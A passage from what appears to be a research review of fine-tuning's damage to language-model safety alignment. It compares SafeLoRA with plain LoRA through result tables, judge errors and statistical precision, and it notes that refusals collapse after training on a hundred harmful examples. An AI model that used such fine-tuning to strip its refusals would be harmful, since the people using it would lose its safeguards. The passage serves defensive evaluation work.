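| Llama-1B, science | 26.1, 9.4 | 55.4, 10.8 | 46.3, 6.0 | 47.4, 8.3 |
| Llama-8B, science | 48.1, 5.1 | 74.1, 3.6 | 67.7, 3.3 | 69.9, 6.7 |
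| Qwen-4B, science | 29.5, 27.0 | 75.3, 14.2 | 76.8, 8.3 | 76.8, 8.3 |
| Qwen-8B, science | 23.7, 6.8 | 77.7, 5.7 | 67.8, 6.6 | 75.9, 9.7 |

On maths, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint of Llama-8B kept only 17 percent of the accuracy gain, so its low harm rate mostly reflects how little it learned. The most accurate checkpoint kept 97 percent of the gain and still gave fewer than half as many harmful answers as plain LoRA, so SafeLoRA was safer here even at similar accuracy. On science, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint of the same model was both less accurate and less safe than plain LoRA. Across the eight rows, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint beat plain LoRA on both measures three times, lost on both twice, and was safer but less accurate, by between 0.7 and 8 points, in the other three.

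The biggest apparent success came after training on multiple-choice questions. Llama Guard classified 48.7 percent of Qwen-4B's replies as harmful after LoRA training on ARC, and 4.5 percent with the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint, which was 2 points less accurate. But Llama Guard misclassified one-letter replies from several models, including this one, so much of the improvement may come from the model returning to full sentences.

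### Which results hold up

Differences of a few points between single runs are weak evidence. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-1B on Dolly five times with different random seeds, and after four passes the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The number of test requests also limits precision. With 330 requests and a true rate near 5 percent, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so two such rates must differ by more than 3 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

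Small amounts of damage are a particular problem for the λ² law because it predicts a share of that damage. Maths training raised Llama-8B's harm rate by 1.8 points, and the most accurate SafeLoRA version had a harm rate 1.9 points below the aligned model's. The share of damage remaining is therefore minus 106 percent, which has no useful meaning.

Large changes on free-text tasks are much more reliable evidence. If the answers are coherent, a new seed or a reworded judge prompt can't explain a rise in harmful answers from near zero to more than 50 percent. The collapse of refusals after training on a hundred harmful examples meets this standard, as does the medical result of Farn and colleagues, where merging removed most of the harm without lowering the task score.

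Repeated runs can also make a comparison convincing. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-1B write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned the model on those answers with five seeds. Harmfulness was much lower than after training on the original answers. The Bayesian account predicts this, because the aligned model's own answers are the imaginary data that hold a model near θ_A.

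Experiments on hosted models are harder to interpret. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, and it scored as less harmful than before. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during or after fine-tuning. If so, the score is weak evidence of how training changed the weights.

When a model's weights are open, researchers can measure its refusal margins without a judge by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a refusal and to a compliant answer. However, the result depends on which two answers they compare.
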